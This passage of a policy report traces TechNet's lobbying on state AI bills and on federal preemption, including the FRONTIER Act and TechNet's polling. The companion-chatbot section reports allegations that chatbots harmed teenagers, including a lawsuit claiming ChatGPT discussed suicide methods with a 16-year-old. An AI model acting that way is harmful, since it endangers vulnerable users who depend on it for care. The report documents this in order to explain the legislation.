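TechNet was still asking for changes at the May 2026 hearing, where Wood warned that explanations of adverse decisions could expose proprietary information, according to The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026). He wanted companies to disclose only the categories of information behind a decision, not the sources of that information. The legislature left the details of these explanations to the attorney general's rules, so TechNet may still get some of what it asked for.

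The rewrite is hard to attribute to TechNet, because the governor and attorney general wanted a lighter law before TechNet made its presentation, and the federal lawsuit added pressure at the end. The right to cure is the provision most likely to reflect industry influence, but the Colorado Technology Association and the Colorado Chamber also asked for it.

Civil rights and consumer groups were divided over SB 26-189. The ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition supported it, while Consumer Reports and the workers' rights group Towards Justice asked for amendments, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026). The Colorado AFL-CIO said workers would have less protection without impact assessments. Jade Kelly, a union president, objected that the right to cure removed one of the main protections against discrimination. Serena Oduro of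 the research institute Data & Society wanted annual audits, and the computer scientist Jed Brown wanted to allow private lawsuits because he expected more violations than the attorney general's staff could handle.

The critics have a good point about audits. A rejected applicant who receives a clear explanation still cannot see how the system treated other applicants, and discrimination often shows up only in that comparison. The new law makes individual mistakes easier to correct but does less to uncover patterns of bias.

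### Connecticut, Virginia and Texas

Connecticut's SB 2, by Senator James Maroney, resembled Colorado's law. The state Senate passed it in 2024, but Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto and the House never voted on it. The House also never voted on a revised version in 2025. Legislators passed a later AI bill in 2026.

Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, another bill on high-risk systems, in early 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March, saying it would burden startups and lead to job losses.

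In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione first proposed a Responsible AI Governance Act that required impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care. His second version, HB 149, dropped those duties for private companies and instead banned certain intentional abuses, such as building a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal results alone do not prove a violation. Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill in June 2025. It gives violators 60 days to fix a violation before they face penalties, and it does not let private parties sue.

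The Texas law closely matches TechNet's usual preferences, but no document found so far ties TechNet to the law's narrowing, the Connecticut bill's failures or Youngkin's veto of HB 2094 in Virginia. TechNet's Virginia registrations do not show what its lobbyists said about HB 2094.

### Labels on AI-made content

California's SB 942 is a clearer case of bargaining. Senator Josh Becker's bill required large providers of generative AI to offer a free tool for detecting content made with their systems. Providers also had to embed hidden markers in AI-made images, video and audio so that the tool could recognise the content.

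On August 24, 2024, TechNet wrote to Becker on behalf of itself, CalChamber, CCIA and NetChoice. In the letter, *SB 942 (Becker)*, Hoffman, Daylami and colleagues (2024) said the groups were "proud to remove our opposition" and were now neutral. They still expected the bill to require significant investment, but said the amendments and a delayed start had eased their concerns that the requirements might not be technically feasible or might damage the AI systems.

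Newsom signed the bill the next month. The letter is good evidence of TechNet's own work because its lobbyist, Dylan Hoffman, was the contact for all four groups. TechNet's 87 percent figure obscures mixed results like this one, in which it opposed a bill that became law but obtained changes it could accept.

### Companion chatbots

In 2025 California legislators passed two bills on companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can sustain something like a relationship with a user. Supporters pointed to teenagers who had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer III had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot, campaigned for SB 243. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him. Supporters also argued that chatbots designed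 to keep users talking are especially risky for children, who may mistake simulated affection for real care.

Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 mostly requires chatbot operators to take precautions. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to crisis services. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

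Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have gone further by barring companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversations. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sponsored the bill.

TechNet opposed AB 1064. Robert Boykin, its California director, said the bill's restrictions were vague, created large legal risks and would cut students off from useful learning tools. He considered SB 243 clearer but still had concerns about it.

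Boykin's objection had some force because chatbots produce varied and sometimes unexpected replies, so a company might never be able to show that a harmful one was unforeseeable. The bill's supporters could answer that a company unable to meet that standard should not offer the product to children. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, saying it could lead to a total ban on minors' use of these tools, and signed SB 243 the same day. TechNet preferred SB 243 to AB 1064, but SB 243 contains the kind of private right of action that TechNet had resisted in Colorado.

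When a Colorado committee approved a milder chatbot bill in May 2026, several parent groups also objected, saying it would do more to protect companies than children, The Sum & Substance reported.

### Positions and outcomes

| Bill | Main requirement | TechNet's recorded position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, with annual impact assessments | Amend | Signed in 2024, replaced before it took effect |
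| Colorado SB 25-318 | Revision of SB 24-205 | Amend | Died in committee in May 2025 |
| Colorado SB 25B-004 | At first a rewrite of SB 24-205, then only a delay | Amend (before the bill became a delay) | Signed in August 2025 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notices, explanations and human review of automated decisions | Asked for narrower disclosures | Signed in May 2026, duties start in 2027 |
| Connecticut SB 2 | Duties for developers and deployers of high-risk systems | No document found | Failed in 2024 and 2025 |
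| Virginia HB 2094 | Duties for developers and deployers of high-risk systems | No document found | Vetoed in March 2025 |
| Texas HB 149 | Ban on certain intentional abuses of AI | No document found | Signed in June 2025 |
| California SB 942 | Detection tools and hidden markers for AI-made content | Opposed, then neutral after amendments | Signed in September 2024 |
| California SB 243 | Safety procedures for companion chatbots | Concerns, but preferred it to AB 1064 | Signed in October 2025 |
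| California AB 1064 | No companion chatbots for children if certain harms are foreseeable | Opposed | Vetoed in October 2025 |

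## The campaign for one federal standard, 2023 to 2026

A bill that TechNet helps to stop in one state can return the next year or appear in another state. A federal law overriding state AI laws would end much of this state-by-state lobbying at once. TechNet has supported several attempts at federal preemption since 2025, but none had passed Congress by early December 2026.

### Federal policy before the moratorium

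There is no known TechNet statement on President Biden's 2023 executive order, the AI Safety Institute or the CREATE AI Act, so it is unclear what TechNet asked of the Biden administration. The best evidence from those years is the joint letter against SB 1047, in which TechNet and its co-signers urged California to wait for the institute's guidance.

California would have waited a long time for the federal government to act. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The institute had not been established by law. A Senate committee approved a bill in 2024 to do so, which SIIA endorsed, but Congress never passed it. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A fact sheet from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) puts the center's budget at $15 million a year. Trump's Executive Order 14409, issued in June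 2026, created a voluntary federal review of advanced models before release, according to the law firm Mintz's *AI* (2026).

In its 2026 policy principles, TechNet asked Congress for a risk-based AI framework and full funding for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data. The 2023 CREATE AI Act would have made that program permanent.

TechNet also wants a federal privacy law that would replace state ones, and the history of privacy law helps explain why it wants Congress to act quickly on AI. California passed a comprehensive privacy law in 2018 and nearly 20 states followed, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), a letter to Senate leaders. TechNet was still asking Congress for a national law in 2026. As Congress waits, states pass more laws that a federal one would have to override,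 and more state officials have a reason to defend them.

### The moratorium and the 99 to 1 vote

On May 22, 2025, the House narrowly passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025). The ban would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI or automated decisions, and the bill set no federal rules in their place.

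In late June, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, agreed with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, on a five-year version of the ban, tied to $500 million in broadband money. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the Commerce Secretary could force states to accept both by withholding other broadband funds. Her committee statement, *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, quotes the deal's exemption. States could keep "generally applicable" laws, including those on child online safety and deceptive practices, if the laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

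Linda Moore of TechNet applauded the deal as "a pause on state AI model development legislation", but its text also covered AI systems and automated decision systems. It therefore threatened laws on hiring and lending as well as laws on how companies train AI.

Blackburn soon withdrew her support, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The vote was a clear defeat for TechNet's position, though the margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed.

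### Three more attempts in 2025

In September, Cruz tried a different approach and published a broad AI framework along with the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. The framework called for limits on burdensome state regulation, but the bill dealt only with federal rules. TechNet appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* with 24 others, including Meta, Microsoft and NetChoice. In her statement for TechNet, Moore thanked Cruz for his leadership and did not mention state laws.

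*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by November, Republicans were again circulating language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but Congress left it out of the final bill. At about this time, TechNet published an undated fact sheet defending a "proposed federal standard for AI development" without naming the defence bill.

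Trump then acted alone on December 11, 2025, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast. It put pressure on states but could not repeal their laws. Moore, speaking for TechNet, called the order "an important step" and said Congress needed to act too. She added that states would "still play a vital role" but did not say what that role would be.

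### From the White House framework to the FRONTIER Act

On March 18, 2026, executives from TechNet's member companies met White House officials and 30 members of Congress during their annual lobby day in Washington. The group included Kent Walker of Google, David Zapolsky of Amazon and Chris Lehane of OpenAI. They asked House Republicans for a bipartisan framework with preemption and a continuing role for states in protecting consumers, according to TechNet (2026). TechNet does not mention preemption in its account of the meetings with Democrats, though it says the meeting with House Democrats covered the lack of a federal AI standard.

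Two days later the White House published recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Moore's response for TechNet was more specific. She wanted state laws replaced by federal rules focused on high-risk uses and national security, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developing the technical standards.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at model development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft included federal rules on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes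 Federal* explains.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and offered "nothing in return", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. She was right about the ceiling, but the federal duties were a substantial return. In a TechNet statement to reporters, Moore welcomed the draft without endorsing it, saying it "should help advance the long-overdue conversation".

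In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure California used in SB 1047. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, sets duties by a developer's size over the previous three years:

- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending must publish and follow a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit.
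- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire a licensed verifier, which reports on them at least every six months.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

Section 9 of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The section has no end date. It does not define "new", but the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the section's targets.

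The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* to the act's preemption of state laws and its lack of a route for whistleblowers. But state whistleblower laws would probably still apply, because they fall outside the three preempted areas.

In a July 23 statement for TechNet, Moore said the country needed a federal framework for national security risks and welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation". She did not endorse the bill or mention state laws. The bill would give TechNet the preemption it had sought for frontier models, but it also includes audits and emergency orders that SB 53 does not. Those provisions may explain her caution, and so may divisions among TechNet's members over frontier rules.

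In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would override state AI laws. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). No TechNet statement on the draft has turned up.

### TechNet's case against state laws

In its fact sheet, TechNet bases its case for preemption on four premises: state rules conflict, compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, delay helps China, and states would keep their consumer and child protection laws. How sound these premises are depends on which federal bill TechNet is using them to support.

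As evidence that state rules conflict, Moore usually cites the number of AI bills that states introduced in 2025, but most bills never become law. Broadband Breakfast reported that states enacted only 131 that year, by CCIA's count. Rules can also differ without conflicting. For example, a developer that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will usually meet California's 15-day deadline too. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors themselves call the California, New York and Illinois laws "closely related".

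CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave a better example at a December 2026 panel. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while other rules restrict the personal information they can collect or keep to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he also warned that states could define AI products differently. A company cannot solve such a problem by following the strictest rule. But his main example concerned online safety, and the FRONTIER Act would let states set age verification rules.

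The California Privacy Protection Agency and six state attorneys general told the Senate in June 2025 that fears of a patchwork of state laws were "overstated". They pointed out that state privacy laws have stayed similar because states copy one another's laws and their regulators work together. The signers were defending their own powers, but state laws on frontier AI have followed the same pattern.

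**Costs for small companies.** A startup may need the same legal advice as a large company to understand a new law, but it has less revenue to pay for it. Schruers said some services might leave states where compliance became too difficult. The cost argument is a good one about laws such as Colorado's, which cover many ordinary businesses. It is a weak argument for preempting frontier laws, since SB 53's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act would override frontier laws, which burden small companies least, while keeping most of the state laws that burden them more.

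CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would increase economic growth and therefore tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate is based on CCIA's own assumptions.

**Competition with China.** TechNet says fragmented rules would slow American companies while other countries advance. Duplicate paperwork takes time, but TechNet's fact sheet gives no example of a state law that delayed a model. The state officials replied that technology companies had thrived under state privacy laws and that California had one of the world's largest economies. Their evidence shows that companies can grow under state regulation, though the regulation may still burden them.

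The argument about competition with China also applies to federal rules. A national audit or an order suspending a model could slow a developer more than a state disclosure law would. If speed is the main concern, what the federal standard requires matters at least as much as having a single standard.

TechNet says in a fact sheet that well-designed preemption "would not limit" state laws on child safety, privacy, discrimination or consumer protection. It cites the June 2025 budget bill as one source for this, but the bill's text does not support so broad a promise. The table compares the July 2026 bill with the five-year version of the budget bill's moratorium, for a state bound by that moratorium.

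| Type of state law | Cruz-Blackburn deal, 2025 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety disclosures, audits and incident reports for frontier models | Barred for five years | Barred with no end date |
| Rules on AI in hiring, lending or housing | Barred for five years if aimed at AI | Allowed, unless they regulate catastrophic risk |
| Chatbot rules for children | At risk if they applied only to AI | Allowed |
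| General consumer protection law | Allowed unless it unduly burdened AI | Allowed |

Cantwell warned that the 2025 deal would block proposals such as a New York bill requiring chatbots to refer suicidal users to a hotline. She also listed Colorado's AI Act, bans on rent-setting algorithms and decades-old robocall laws. She overstated some of these threats. She said the deal threatened criminal laws against fake intimate images, but elsewhere in the same statement implied that laws with criminal penalties would survive. Her central point was sound, because many state protections against AI name AI and so would not have qualified for the deal's exemption for "generally applicable" laws. Companies could also have challenged the exempt laws as too burdensome.

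TechNet's promise fits the FRONTIER Act much better. Section 9 expressly protects laws for minors, general laws and rules on how businesses use AI.

### The November 2025 poll

TechNet says the public agrees with it. Its main evidence is a Morning Consult poll of 1,978 registered voters, conducted online from November 22 to 24, 2025, while Republicans were trying to add preemption to the defence bill. TechNet paid for a similar poll in June 2025, when the Senate was considering the moratorium.

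The full questionnaire, TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), first asked voters to choose between "a single national development policy" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". They preferred the national policy by 71 to 29 percent. It then asked a series of questions, most of which presented arguments for a national standard. In one, the pollsters told voters there had been over 1,000 state bills and asked whether this "fragmented system" would make it harder to beat China. Only one question presented the opposing argument, that federal regulation was too slow and states should lead. When the pollsters repeated the original choice, 75 percent chose the national policy.

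TechNet put the 75 percent figure in its headline. The 71 percent figure measures opinion better, though the difference is small. The larger problem is that respondents could not say they were undecided or choose a national minimum that let states go further. In another question, 70 percent agreed that national standards "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents". Many of those who wanted a national policy may therefore have had a national minimum in mind.

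TechNet also changed the meaning of one result. In the poll, 68 percent agreed that state and local authorities "should not set national security standards" for AI. TechNet's *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy* dropped the word "national" and reported that voters did not want states to set "security standards".

Opponents of preemption have their own polls. In May 2025, Common Sense Media and Echelon Insights found strong opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI safety laws. *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025), a press release issued the day before TechNet's November poll began, reported opposition to putting preemption in the defence bill. The same week as TechNet's poll, Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) found that 70 percent of 2,257 likely voters did not trust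 AI companies to give safety enough priority. These results can all be true, because a voter can want one national policy and still oppose blocking state laws before Congress has written that policy.

Polls by news organisations are a better check, although none found so far repeats TechNet's question. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of China. They agreed much less on who should regulate AI. A May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters found broad agreement that AI needs regulation. These results weaken TechNet's claim that voters share its concern about speed, but they leave open the question of federal or state control.

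### A floor or a ceiling

The FRONTIER Act is awaiting action in House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless it passes first. Democrats will hold the House majority in the new Congress.

Trahan has already changed her position on preemption. On November 19 she published a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast. She has not released the full text, so it is unclear how courts would decide which law is more protective. For example, a state might set a shorter deadline than Congress for reporting incidents but require companies to report fewer kinds of incident.

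A federal floor would defeat much of TechNet's purpose, because a company would still have to follow every stricter state law. But it could reduce the differences between states if the federal rules were strong enough that few legislatures wanted to add to them. Alan Butler of EPIC made a similar case at the December panel. He wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. Schruers said companies needed a "harmonized national approach" and that preemption "for its own sake" was not the goal.

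Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, wanted Congress to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Keith reported that Fiefia objected to the June draft's three-year ban on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies even more strongly to the July bill, which has no end date.

The National Governors Association took a similar position on November 22. Its principles would leave national and international risks to the federal government and let states protect their residents (Stanciuc 2026, *'Humans must stay in control'*). The governors also wanted federal and state rules to avoid duplication, which is close to TechNet's complaint about a patchwork. But the four governors leading the effort, two from each party, urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws.

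In its available statements, TechNet has not said whether it would accept a floor. Its most recent statement on a preemption bill is Moore's July 23 response to the FRONTIER Act, issued four months before Trahan proposed the change. In September, TechNet sent NIST comments on a narrower subject, a draft guide to the documentation companies publish about their AI systems.
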